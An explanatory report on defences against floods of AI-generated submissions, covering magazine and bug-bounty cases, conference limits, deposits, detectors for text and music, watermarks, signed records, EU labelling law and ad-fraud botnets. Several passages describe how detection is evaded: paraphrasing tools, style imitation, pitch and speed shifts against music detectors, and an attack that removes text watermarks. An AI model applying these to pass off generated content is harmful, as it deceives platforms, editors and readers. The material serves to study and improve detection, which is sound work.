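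The magazine reopened in March 2023 and has since coped with much larger surges. In 2025 it received 14,805 submissions, not counting the generated stories that led to bans (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). Clarke wrote software that checks each submission for signs he keeps secret and sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, so his other readers can work on the main queue.

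A filter used this way can make mistakes without doing much harm. Wrongly flagged stories wait between a few hours and a couple of weeks longer, and Clarke has published some of them. He bans authors only when he is certain, and being 99% sure is not enough.

The system creates substantial extra work for Clarke, and the work is increasing. Total and suspicious submissions each rose by about 130 a month in 2025, so suspicious ones may account for nearly all of the growth. None of the suspicious stories reached the second round of reading.

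A magazine can protect its readers more simply by limiting the total number of submissions. Strange Horizons, another fiction magazine, planned to close its general submissions in April 2025 after receiving 1,000 stories. A limit keeps the workload manageable, but generated stories can use up the places. If the share of generated stories had been the same as at Clarkesworld in February 2023, they would have taken about 417 of the 1,000 places. People who write quickly with a model are also well placed to submit early.

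Clarke's approach also depends on his not wanting any generated stories. A software project can't safely ignore a report of a real security flaw just because a model found it.

### Bad reports at curl, then too many good ones

The program curl transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), writes that the project confirmed 87 flaws and paid more than $100,000 before ending the rewards on January 31, 2026.

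After six years, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports, of which 78 (15%) were confirmed flaws, 104 were ordinary bugs and only 11 had the label "AI slop". In 2025 the confirmation rate fell below 5%. The final total of 87 confirmed flaws implies nine more after that count, and at the lower rate the team would have had to judge more than 180 reports to find them.

People had suggested charging a small fee per report. Stenberg thought international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. He ended curl's reward instead, hoping to remove the motive for inventing flaws. But the reward can't fully explain curl's trouble, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly.

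Reports to curl dropped substantially after the bounty ended, but the project had also moved to a different reporting system, which may have confused some senders. It moved back on March 1, still without rewards. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, which Stenberg puts in *The pressure* at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. These reports were much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the confirmation rate returned to about 15–16% and that nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance.

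Better reports increased the workload because, for each real flaw, the team has to write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an explanation. Half a report a day with a 5% confirmation rate yields about nine real flaws a year, while one a day at 15% yields about 55. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports and thought he might soon have to cut his hours, yet every flaw confirmed in the previous few years had been of low or medium severity.

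Ending the bounty may have improved the reports by driving away people who only wanted money. Better AI tools are probably the larger cause, since maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in an informal poll.

Even the good reports tend to exaggerate. In a batch of 45 findings produced with AI, Stenberg (2026) classed five as security flaws, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining one would have introduced the flaw it warned about. A strict filter for security flaws would have discarded 36 bugs worth fixing.

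For proposed code changes, curl has a better defence. About 200 automated checks run first, and nobody spends time on a change until it passes them. This reduces *t* without turning anyone away, but it works only where software can do much of the judging.

### STOC's limit of five papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027 its committee adopted several experimental rules, described in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. No one may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, let the conference post the paper publicly and record a video explaining it.

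The committee expected more mediocre papers, but it also worried about good ones, because AI tools had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. A paper written this way would pass a filter for quality, but its author couldn't answer questions about the result at a conference.

On November 3, 2026, the day after the deadline, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, slightly more than the 1,200–1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The number under review may be lower, because STOC treats any paper without a video by November 16 as withdrawn, according to its *Author Video Instructions*.

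It is impossible to say how many papers would have arrived without the limit. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines came earlier, when AI tools were weaker. A limit of five papers per author still leaves plenty of room for growth. If most authors submit one paper, they could all submit two without coming near the limit. At least one author reached it.

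ICLR, a machine learning conference, set a much looser limit of 20 papers per author, but allowed only one for people who had never published at a major conference in the field. ICLR said the aim was to "rate-limit" submissions. It still received 60,000, three times as many as the year before. The stricter rule for newcomers makes it less useful to add unknown names to author lists, but it also restricts honest students. Any per-author limit depends on each name belonging to a different real person.

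*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that STOC's low limit might also hurt students whose adviser works on many papers, since the adviser can put their name on only five.

The video is a more interesting measure because somebody who understands a proof can explain it for 20 or 30 minutes with little preparation, while somebody who only prompted a model has to learn the proof first. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take nearly 700 hours in all, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Computational Complexity raises the concern that this will count against non-native English speakers.

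The video also doesn't stop an author who uses AI to write five good papers and understands all of them. Even if only one committee member reads each paper, 1,665 papers come to about 17 for each of the 99 members, up from eight. A conference can recruit more reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, an AI conference, tripled its committee to 28,000 when its submissions doubled to nearly 29,000. But peer review relies heavily on unpaid early-career researchers, who are already overburdened.

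*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes reducing the reading instead. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length for software to check, and reviewers would judge only whether the work was worth doing. This seems promising for proofs and for experiments with complete records, but reviewers may struggle to judge importance from a brief that a model has made as persuasive as possible.

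Universities could also reduce the reward for volume. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards. A fourth paper would not improve its author's job prospects, so the proposal may discourage mass production more than a limit of five at one conference.

### What employers lost when letters became cheap

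Employers used to learn something about applicants' ability from the effort behind an application, which economists call a costly signal. Suppose that looking capable is worth $4 to an applicant, and that a tailored letter costs a capable person $2 of time and a weak one $6. Only capable people will write one, so an employer can trust it. If a language model cuts both costs to a few cents, everybody sends a tailored letter and employers can no longer use it to tell applicants apart.

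Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this loss on Freelancer.com, where people send a written proposal with each bid for a short coding job. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to see how long the applicant had spent on it. They could also tell which proposals came from an AI writing tool the site introduced in April 2023.

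Before language models were available, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers put more effort into tailored proposals, and that effort predicted whether they would complete the job. After language models arrived, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the job would be completed. Among proposals written with the site's tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

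Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it without any written signals. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once applicants could compete only on price and visible records. Employers lost almost nothing overall because the lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers.

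These hiring figures come from a simulation of the complete loss of written signals. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also studied Freelancer, likewise found that cover letters had become less informative, but it found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. The wage result is harder to reconcile with the simulation than the matching result. The matching result is easy to reconcile because the simulated hiring rate fell by only 1.5%, and a steady rate could hide a change in who gets the jobs.

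The studies also differ on what employers can use instead of cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* suggests that other credible signals may have reduced the loss on Freelancer. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation on the site, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. If they are right, employers need a new test, such as a short paid trial, more than a better way to read letters.

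### Paying with computing time

If writing no longer takes effort, readers could require senders to spend something else, such as computing time. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. The puzzle would depend on the message and the recipient, so a sender couldn't reuse an answer. Sending millions of messages would therefore take a great deal of computing power, though someone writing to a few friends would hardly notice the delay.

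In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They based one calculation on what would make spam unprofitable and the other on what spammers could do with hijacked computers. In both cases, the puzzle would have to be so hard that many legitimate senders could not have kept up their normal volume of email, judging by records from a large internet provider.

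A simplified example shows how puzzles that limit spammers also slow honest bulk senders. If each message requires a ten-second puzzle, one computer can send 8,640 messages a day, and a million hijacked machines can send 8.6 billion. To hold each machine to 100 messages a day, the puzzle must take more than 14 minutes. An honest club with one computer and 10,000 members would then need 100 days to send a single newsletter. Dwork and Naor's proposal included a secret shortcut for approved bulk senders, but someone would have to decide which senders to approve.

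Requiring senders to spend computing time is an even worse way to protect human readers. If a rented processor costs 5 cents an hour, a puzzle must take 100 hours of processing to cost the sender $5. An author with an old laptop would wait for days, while a company with a data centre would barely notice.

### Fees and refundable deposits

In *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that strangers put down a cash deposit with each message. The recipient could keep the deposit or return it after reading. They reasoned that senders often have better information than any filter about whether a message is worth reading. A deposit makes it expensive to send messages they know are worthless, and compensates the recipient for the time spent reading them.

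In the notation used earlier for floods, an item costs *c* to make and has a chance *q* of earning *r*. Let *D* be the deposit and *k* the chance that the reader keeps it. Sending the item then pays if

*q* × *r* > *c* + *k* × *D*.

An ordinary fee is the case where *k* is 1. A project might pay $500 for each real security flaw and return the deposit for any report made in good faith, even a mistaken one.

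| Sender | Chance of earning $500 | Cost per report | Chance of losing deposit | Profit with no charge | With a $10 fee | With a $10 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass sender with a poor model | 0.2% | $0.10 | 95% | $0.90 | –$9.10 | –$8.60 |
| Honest beginner | 2% | $4 | 30% | $6 | –$4 | $3 |
| Experienced researcher | 15% | $40 | 5% | $35 | $25 | $34.50 |
| Mass sender with a good model | 15% | $2 | 5% | $73 | $63 | $72.50 |

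The deposit deters the mass sender with a poor model without driving away the beginner, as the fee would. But the results in the table depend on everyone having $10 to spare. A researcher who earns $5 a day may be unable to go without two days' pay for several weeks, however good the report is, and someone with no bank card can't pay at all.

A smaller deposit would exclude fewer of these people. In the example, $1 is enough because the mass sender makes only 90 cents per report. The sender would make more if the model improved, and at a success rate of 1 in 50 the deposit would have to exceed $10. The project could also waive the deposit for people who have a good record or are recommended by somebody who does. Fraudsters would then have a reason to buy old accounts, as they do on review sites, and newcomers with little money would still need somebody to vouch for them.

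Deposits also tempt the people who read submissions to keep money unfairly. A magazine with Clarkesworld's 14,805 submissions could collect almost $150,000 a year by keeping a $10 deposit on each one. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove the temptation, but then the money would not pay for reading submissions.

No reasonable deposit deters the mass sender with a good model, who is in a similar position to the people who flooded curl with valid reports. A project might instead charge a $50 fee to pay for an hour of a reviewer's time. The mass sender would still make $23 per report and keep sending them, while the experienced researcher would lose $15 per report and stop. Stenberg would rather have the companies that depend on curl, and so benefit from the repairs, pay for more developers, but he did not expect many to volunteer.

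## Can generated content be recognised reliably?

A service that bans generated songs or an editor who bans generated stories has to recognise them first. There are three main ways to do this. A classifier checks for traces that models leave by accident. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the company running the model adds on purpose. A signed record is a note in the file that states where the content came from. Only a classifier works without help from the company whose model made the content, so it is the most useful against fraud.

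### Detectors for text

To build a classifier, a developer collects passages that people wrote, has language models write others on the same subjects and at the same lengths, and trains software to give the generated ones higher scores. Without that matching, the software might learn to recognise a subject instead of generated text. The user then picks a threshold above which a passage counts as generated. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human-written passages but misses more generated ones.

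Clarkesworld's editor called detectors unreliable in 2023, and general-purpose language models did no better than guessing when researchers asked them to pick out generated reviews. Purpose-built classifiers now do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial classifiers on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages from four language models. The ranges below cover different models and types of text.

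| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human novel extracts and résumés, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Human Amazon reviews, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Human passages under 50 words, wrongly flagged | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | Not tested |
| Generated novel extracts and résumés, missed | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| Generated Amazon reviews, missed | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5% | 0–1.6% |
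| Generated passages under 50 words, missed | 0–22% | 0–44% | Not tested |
| Generated passages after paraphrasing, missed | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |

The novel extracts and résumés averaged roughly 800 to 1,000 words, and the Amazon reviews about 80. The highest miss rates for very short passages come from news snippets, but there were so few snippets that each error moved the rate by 11 percentage points.

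These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose most of the thresholds using the same passages they tested. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the generated ones. But a detector that wrongly flags one human passage in 660 could still make no errors in a sample that size, and at that rate a site with 100,000 human-written reviews a day would wrongly flag about 150 of them. The human passages also came from public collections, which the companies may have used to train their detectors.

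Results for one detector are a poor guide to how another will perform. An older open-source classifier, trained on the output of a 2019 model, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of them at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so a user who wanted a false positive rate of 0.5% or less could achieve it only by flagging almost nothing.

To test paraphrasing, Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites generated text to make it look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the rewritten text for most types of text, while Pangram still caught nearly all of it. The rewriting can also damage the text, which matters more to an honest author than to a spammer. In one of the published examples, StealthGPT added a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" that did not appear in the original.

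Evading detection may not require a special tool. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on passages of about 500 words. When a model wrote from a short prompt, each product missed 1% or less of the passages. When the model was given five passages by a real author and told to imitate the style, the products missed 10% to 18% overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific writing. (Pangram's 10% falls to 6% if a verdict of "mixed" counts as a detection.) Sellers of fake reviews have plenty of real ones to imitate, but reviews are much shorter than these passages, so the miss rates may not apply to them.

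### Traces in generated music

Most music generators compose a song in compressed form, then use a decoder to expand it into sound. For *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), who work for Deezer, ran each of 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of a decoder without composing anything new. The copies had the same melodies, genres and file quality as the originals, so a classifier could separate them only by the traces of the decoder. The best classifier was right 99.8% of the time, using snippets of less than a second. It also recognised 99.9% of snippets from songs that the generator MusicGen had composed from scratch.

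These traces are faint peaks at regular frequencies, according to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026). A decoder raises the number of sound values per second in several steps, and each step leaves peaks. A step from 11,025 values per second to 44,100, for example, leaves them at 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. The positions depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it, so a very small program can check for them and a person can see why it flagged a song.

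The same property makes such a detector easy to fool. Speeding a song up by 10% moves the peak at 11,025 hertz to about 12,130, which no longer matches the pattern the detector learned. In Afchar and colleagues' test, shifting the pitch by up to two semitones cut detection from almost 100% to between 1% and 3% for the two most realistic decoder families. The classifier still recognised 99% of the real tracks, so it seems to treat anything without familiar traces as human. It therefore also missed nearly everything from decoder families that were absent from its training. Retraining restored its accuracy, but only against changes and decoders the developers already knew about. Afchar and colleagues compare this retraining to updating antivirus software.

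Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom also work for Deezer, fixed part of the problem. On a logarithmic scale, changing a song's speed shifts the pattern of peaks sideways without changing its shape, so their detector slides a template along the scale until it matches. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged songs that are fake, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On altered songs from the generator Suno, the new method scored 0.986, while the older one scored 0.675 even after training on altered songs. With pitch shifting, the new method's score fell to 0.279, though a different threshold would probably help. The method also needs retraining for each new generator, which takes minutes once somebody has collected examples.

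*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of 11 detectors on music from ten generators, reached similar conclusions about Deezer's published method. It also shows how misleading a single accuracy figure can be. The table compares Deezer's method with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network trained on pictures of the sound's frequencies.

| Test | Deezer's published method | ResNet18 |
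|---|---|---|
| Generated tracks missed, all generators known | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Suno tracks missed, Suno absent from training | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Udio tracks missed, Udio absent from training | 61.3% | 0.9% |
| Riffusion tracks missed, Riffusion absent from training | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Generated tracks missed after pitch and speed changes | 93.6% | 11.3% |
| Human tracks flagged, familiar collections | 2.0% | 0.0% |
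| Human tracks flagged, unfamiliar archive from before 2010 | 5.6% | 71.6% |

ResNet18 looks far better until the last row, where it wrongly flags most of the music. A service that had tested it only on familiar collections would not have discovered this problem until musicians complained.

RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports that Deezer said in July 2026 that it filters 99.9% of generated music. This figure is for Deezer's live system, which may be considerably better than the published method. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) says that the system covers the most prolific generators, including Suno and Udio, and that Deezer has made "significant progress" on recognising music from generators without specific training data. If most uploads come from a few well-known generators, 99.9% is believable for music from those generators.

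The figure is harder to believe for all generated music, because Deezer cannot count the tracks it fails to notice. If 90,000 generated tracks arrive each day and the figure is right, Deezer misses only 90. A fraudster who alters every file or uses an unfamiliar generator could add thousands more without changing the company's estimate. The figure also leaves out false positives, which matters because a filter that blocked every song would catch 100% of the generated ones.

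### How a watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, changes how the model makes that choice. It gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, computed from a secret key and the last few words. The model then draws two candidates according to their usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one of them at random if the scores are equal.

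Suppose the sentence so far is "The meeting was".

| Next word | Usual chance | Secret score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| brief | 30% | 1 | 45% |
| quick | 20% | 1 | 30% |

"Short" wins only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The scores would differ if the preceding words were different, and "short" might then get the 1. Over many sentences each word appears about as often as it normally would, so a reader notices nothing. The full system runs several rounds for each word, with fresh scores each time, so each word carries more evidence.

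Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores. About half of the words in ordinary text score 1, compared with about 65% in watermarked text with choices like the one above, even with a single round. A watermarked passage of 200 such words would contain about 131 ones instead of 100, and chance alone would produce at least that many in about one in 100,000 passages without a watermark. A watermarked passage of 20 words would contain about 13 instead of 10, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about 13% of the time. Watermarks are therefore hard to detect reliably in short reviews.

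Nature Asia reports that Google DeepMind compared about 20 million responses from its Gemini model and found no loss of quality with the version of the watermark that preserves the usual word frequencies. Claude, Anthropic's model, uses a variant of the same scheme. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark is weak where only one word is right, as in a sum or much computer code. In the example, both draws would then produce the same word, so its score would carry no information.

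Anthropic's key also does not help identify text from other companies' models. A review site would need access to a detector from every major provider, and would still miss text from a downloadable model whose user had turned off the watermark.

### Signed records

C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. The program that makes a picture calculates a short code, called a hash, from the picture's contents and puts it in a note with details such as the program's name. It then signs the note with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and calculate the hash again. If somebody has changed the picture since, the two hashes will differ.

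A signed record attached to a file gives much firmer evidence than a classifier's score, but it is easy to lose. Taking a screenshot produces a new file without the record, and many websites remove the record when they process uploads, so its absence proves nothing. A valid signature shows only who vouched for the file. Someone could display a generated picture on a screen, photograph it with a camera that signs its photos, and get a genuine record for a photograph of generated content.

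Signed records may help honest creators, such as photographers answering false accusations, more than they help detect fraud, because spammers can delete theirs.

### Must detection fail as models improve?

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proved a limit on every possible detector. Let *d* be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest gap any test can achieve between the share of machine passages it flags and the share of human passages it flags. It ranges from 0, where no test can tell the two apart, to 1, where a perfect test exists.

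A detector that wrongly flags a share *x* of human passages can then catch at most *x* + *d* of the machine ones, and of course never more than all of them. Averaging that limit over every *x* from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2,

where AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random machine passage a higher score than a random human one. Guessing achieves 0.5. If *d* is 0.1, no detector can do better than 0.595, and one that wrongly flags 1% of human passages can catch at most 11% of the generated ones.

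Sadasivan and colleagues expected *d* to shrink as models became better at imitating people. This forecast is not part of their proof, and the 2025 results do not yet support it. Pangram's lowest AUROC in Jabarian and Imas's main test was 0.998, for restaurant reviews. Taken at face value, the formula allows that score only if *d* was at least 0.93. But *d* depends on the texts being compared, and Epoch AI's results suggest that it is smaller when a model imitates a particular author.

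Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can judge many passages together. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of machine passages and 50% of human ones, and nothing else separates them, so *d* is 0.1. If a service checks 100 passages from each account and flags every account that uses the phrase in 55 or more, it will wrongly flag 18% of people and miss 13% of machines. With 1,000 passages and a threshold of 550, both error rates fall below 0.1%. The same approach works for any *d* above zero, though the number of passages needed can grow with 1/*d*², so a distance ten times smaller may need a hundred times as many.

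The two results are compatible, because a batch of passages has a larger *d* than a single one. The disagreement is about which case is realistic. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument requires a batch from a single source, with passages that don't depend too heavily on one another, and a detector that counts the right differences. Unlike a teacher with one essay, a platform flooded with generated content has such a batch. But an operator can divide the output among thousands of accounts, so the platform would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

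A watermark avoids the problem of a small *d* by adding a difference that only the key reveals. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) argues that a determined attacker can remove the watermark. The paper calls a watermark strong if nobody can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text, and proves that no watermark is strong if two assumptions hold. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still a good answer to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can, over many steps, lead to a wide range of other good answers.

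An attacker can remove a watermark by repeatedly changing the text and keeping each change only if the text is still good. The text gradually drifts towards a random good answer. Most good answers cannot carry the watermark, because the detector would then constantly flag text from other sources. The watermark therefore eventually disappears. The attacker needs neither the watermark's key nor the original model. Zhang and colleagues used this method to remove several existing watermarks with little loss of quality.

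Both assumptions seem reasonable for a product review, which can be worded in many ways. They are less reasonable for a mathematical proof, where a small change often introduces an error, but a proof also leaves fewer word choices for embedding a watermark. Watermarks work best when people aren't trying to hide that they used a model. The attack can take hundreds of changes and checks per text, so a spammer would probably find it cheaper to use a model without a watermark.

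### Labelling law

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice, with about 190 signatories, generally asks providers to combine several kinds of mark. Combining them makes sense because a screenshot that removes a signed record may leave a watermark in the picture intact.

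People and companies that use the systems have separate duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) says they must disclose deepfakes, and also generated text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar, is exempt.

These rules leave large gaps in attention markets. An ordinary generated song or kettle review does not seem to need a visible label, so the public would depend on platforms to read the hidden marks. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further by requiring platforms to check uploaded files for marks. Short texts are another gap. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the European code set a watermarking threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, because watermarking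 can harm the quality of shorter texts. The Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test averaged about half that length.

The law may still reduce casual misuse, since most people will use a well-known service and won't bother to remove its marks. Somebody running a fraud for profit has a good reason to remove them.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Even a perfect detector would show only that a model was used, which is a poor indicator of fraud or quality, as the cases of Michael Smith and curl showed. Intent is just as hard to infer, because a musician and a fraudster can use the same generator with the same settings.

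Many works are also partly written by a person and partly by a model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release drafted by a person could carry an AI mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. Anthropic says that light proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but that a translation carries it because Claude chooses every word. The watermark will therefore be present in a novel that a person spent three years writing and had Claude translate, but absent from one that Claude wrote and a person then rewrote sentence by sentence.

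Music raises the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues used a generator to remix human recordings, guided by suggestions from professional musicians. Deezer's published method classed 37% of the remixes as human, while ResNet18 classed none as human. The benchmark counts the 37% as errors, but a service that wanted to exclude only fully generated songs might consider them correct. Dugelay and colleagues therefore recommend that services state which kinds of AI involvement they flag, and have a person review a score before anyone loses money because of it.

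## What have two decades of ad fraud shown about detecting fake traffic?

An advertiser can know who or what made a web page and still not know whether anybody saw the ad on it. Fraudsters have been faking ad views and clicks for about two decades, so there is a long record of how they respond when detection improves. The industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for views and clicks that advertisers should not have to pay for. The term includes fraud, but also visits from bots that search engines and archives send to read web pages without meaning to deceive anyone. AI agents that visit pages on behalf of real customers now make it harder to decide which traffic is invalid.

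### How advertisers buy an ad

Advertisers usually pay for a search ad only when somebody clicks it. A search company such as Google or Microsoft shows the ad beside its own results and also supplies it to partner websites, called publishers, which typically receive 70% of the price of each click. A publisher may pass the ad on to a smaller publisher for a share of that money, and the smaller one may do the same. Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, found chains of up to 13 web domains. The search company often doesn't know who is at the end of the chain.

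Advertisers more often pay per view for display and video ads. While a page loads, the publisher's sales platform sends a bid request describing the page, the device and the visitor. Buying platforms bid on behalf of advertisers, and the winner's ad appears a fraction of a second later. The buyer never sees the visitor, so it has to rely on the description.

A publisher can create fake traffic by running bots on its own pages, or buy visits from a dealer without asking where they come from. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes how the owners of botnets (networks of infected computers under one operator's control) sell visits to publishers that resell them to ad networks. A seller can also make up the page or device in a bid request, and malware can redirect a real person's clicks.

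### Moves and countermoves

The first click bots were scripts that requested the same ad repeatedly, and ad networks could catch them by counting the clicks from each internet address. Clickbot.A, which two Google researchers described in 2007, evaded this check by spreading its clicks across more than 100,000 infected computers. Dave, Guha and Zhang's *ViceROI* (2013) describes a later botnet, TDL4, that clicked only once a day from each address. TDL4 also used each infected computer's real browser and tied its clicks to the owner's activity, so checks on the browser and on user behaviour also failed.

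ZeroAccess, a botnet of an estimated 1.9 million computers in August 2013, had two parts that committed click fraud. One opened web pages in a hidden browser window and clicked on the ads. The other, which Pearce and colleagues named Serpent, sent a copy of the computer owner's search queries to the botnet's server, which replied with links to related ads. When the owner clicked on an ordinary search result, Serpent opened one of the ads instead. No test for human behaviour could catch this, because the visitor was human and interested in roughly the right subject.

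Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed these clicks on December 5, 2013. Pearce and colleagues then searched a large ad network's records for traffic sellers whose clicks had collapsed at the time of the seizure. Some honest sellers' clicks had collapsed too, for example because an advertiser's budget had run out. Traffic also varied so much that a standard statistical test flagged many sellers even on days with no seizure. The researchers had to combine this evidence with lists of infected addresses and inspect the candidates by hand, and they were confident about only 54 sellers.

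The ZeroAccess botnet's operators restored the fraud within hours of the seizure, then stopped it the next day with an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG". They resumed in March 2014 without the search hijacking. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* describes a later revival of a "much-diminished" botnet, so the seizure did lasting damage but did not end the fraud.

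Methbot needed no infected computers. Between September 2014 and December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres and programmed them to load real ads on blank pages, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*. The scheme defeated three kinds of check:

- Lists of data-centre addresses failed because Zhukov leased more than 765,000 addresses and registered them in the names of American home internet providers.
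- Behavioural tests failed because the bots moved an imaginary mouse, stopped videos halfway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook.
- Checks on the website's name failed because the bots claimed to be visiting the pages of more than 6,000 real publishers, including The New York Times.

Zhukov received a ten-year prison sentence in 2021 for taking more than $7 million. Michael Smith, who took a similar sum from music services, received 18 months, though he pleaded guilty and Zhukov went to trial.

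A second scheme, 3ve, went back to using hijacked computers, which have real home IP addresses. American prosecutors alleged in 2018 that its operators controlled more than 1.7 million of them and caused businesses to pay more than $29 million for ads that no person saw. The FBI, Google and about 20 other companies helped dismantle the operation, according to The Record's *"King of fraud" sentenced to 10 years in prison*. That article treats Methbot and 3ve as one botnet, although prosecutors described two.

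Fraudsters can now use devices that were compromised before they were sold. *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a botnet called BADBOX 2.0 used 10 million televisions to make 5 billion fake ad requests a week. In November 2026 Google banned the manufacturer Videostrong for building a backdoor into 1.3 million TV boxes, which ad-fraud and proxy operators had paid to access (Rijo, 2026, *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*). A residential proxy service sends its customers' traffic through other people's home connections, so a bot in a data centre can appear to be in someone's home, and blocking its address would also block the household.

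Later that month, HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, announced in *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0, an Ad Fraud Operation* (2026) that it had disrupted a successor botnet. The botnet's backdoor came preinstalled on cheap Android devices, according to Faisal's *BADBOX 3.0 Returns as the Biggest Ad Fraud Operation Ever Disclosed* (2026). The security news site ThreatRoundup (2026) reported that the devices played video ads in hidden windows while posing as legitimate streaming apps, and also joined 11 residential proxy networks.

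BADBOX 3.0 also reported ads that no device had played. Streaming services often insert ads into a programme on a server, and that server, rather than the television, reports the view. A fraudster who imitates such a server doesn't need a television, so checks that run on the viewer's device have nothing to examine.

### Looking for implausible earnings

ViceROI relies on the economics of fraud rather than on judging whether a visitor is a bot. Its premise is that fraud must pay better than honest publishing to be worthwhile, because it carries a risk of punishment. A fraudster has little control over the market price of infected computers or cheap labour, and so must earn more from each user, through more clicks or more expensive ones.

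The method takes the revenue that each user generates for a publisher and converts it to a logarithm, since the amounts vary enormously. It then sorts the results and records *N* evenly spaced points, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, with *N* = 100 in the tests. Averaging the same points across a few trusted publishers gives a baseline, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ. The method flags a publisher if

Σₖ |*q*ₖ − *b*ₖ| > *Nτ*,

where *τ* sets how much deviation the network tolerates. The network then stops charging for clicks from users in the abnormal part of the distribution.

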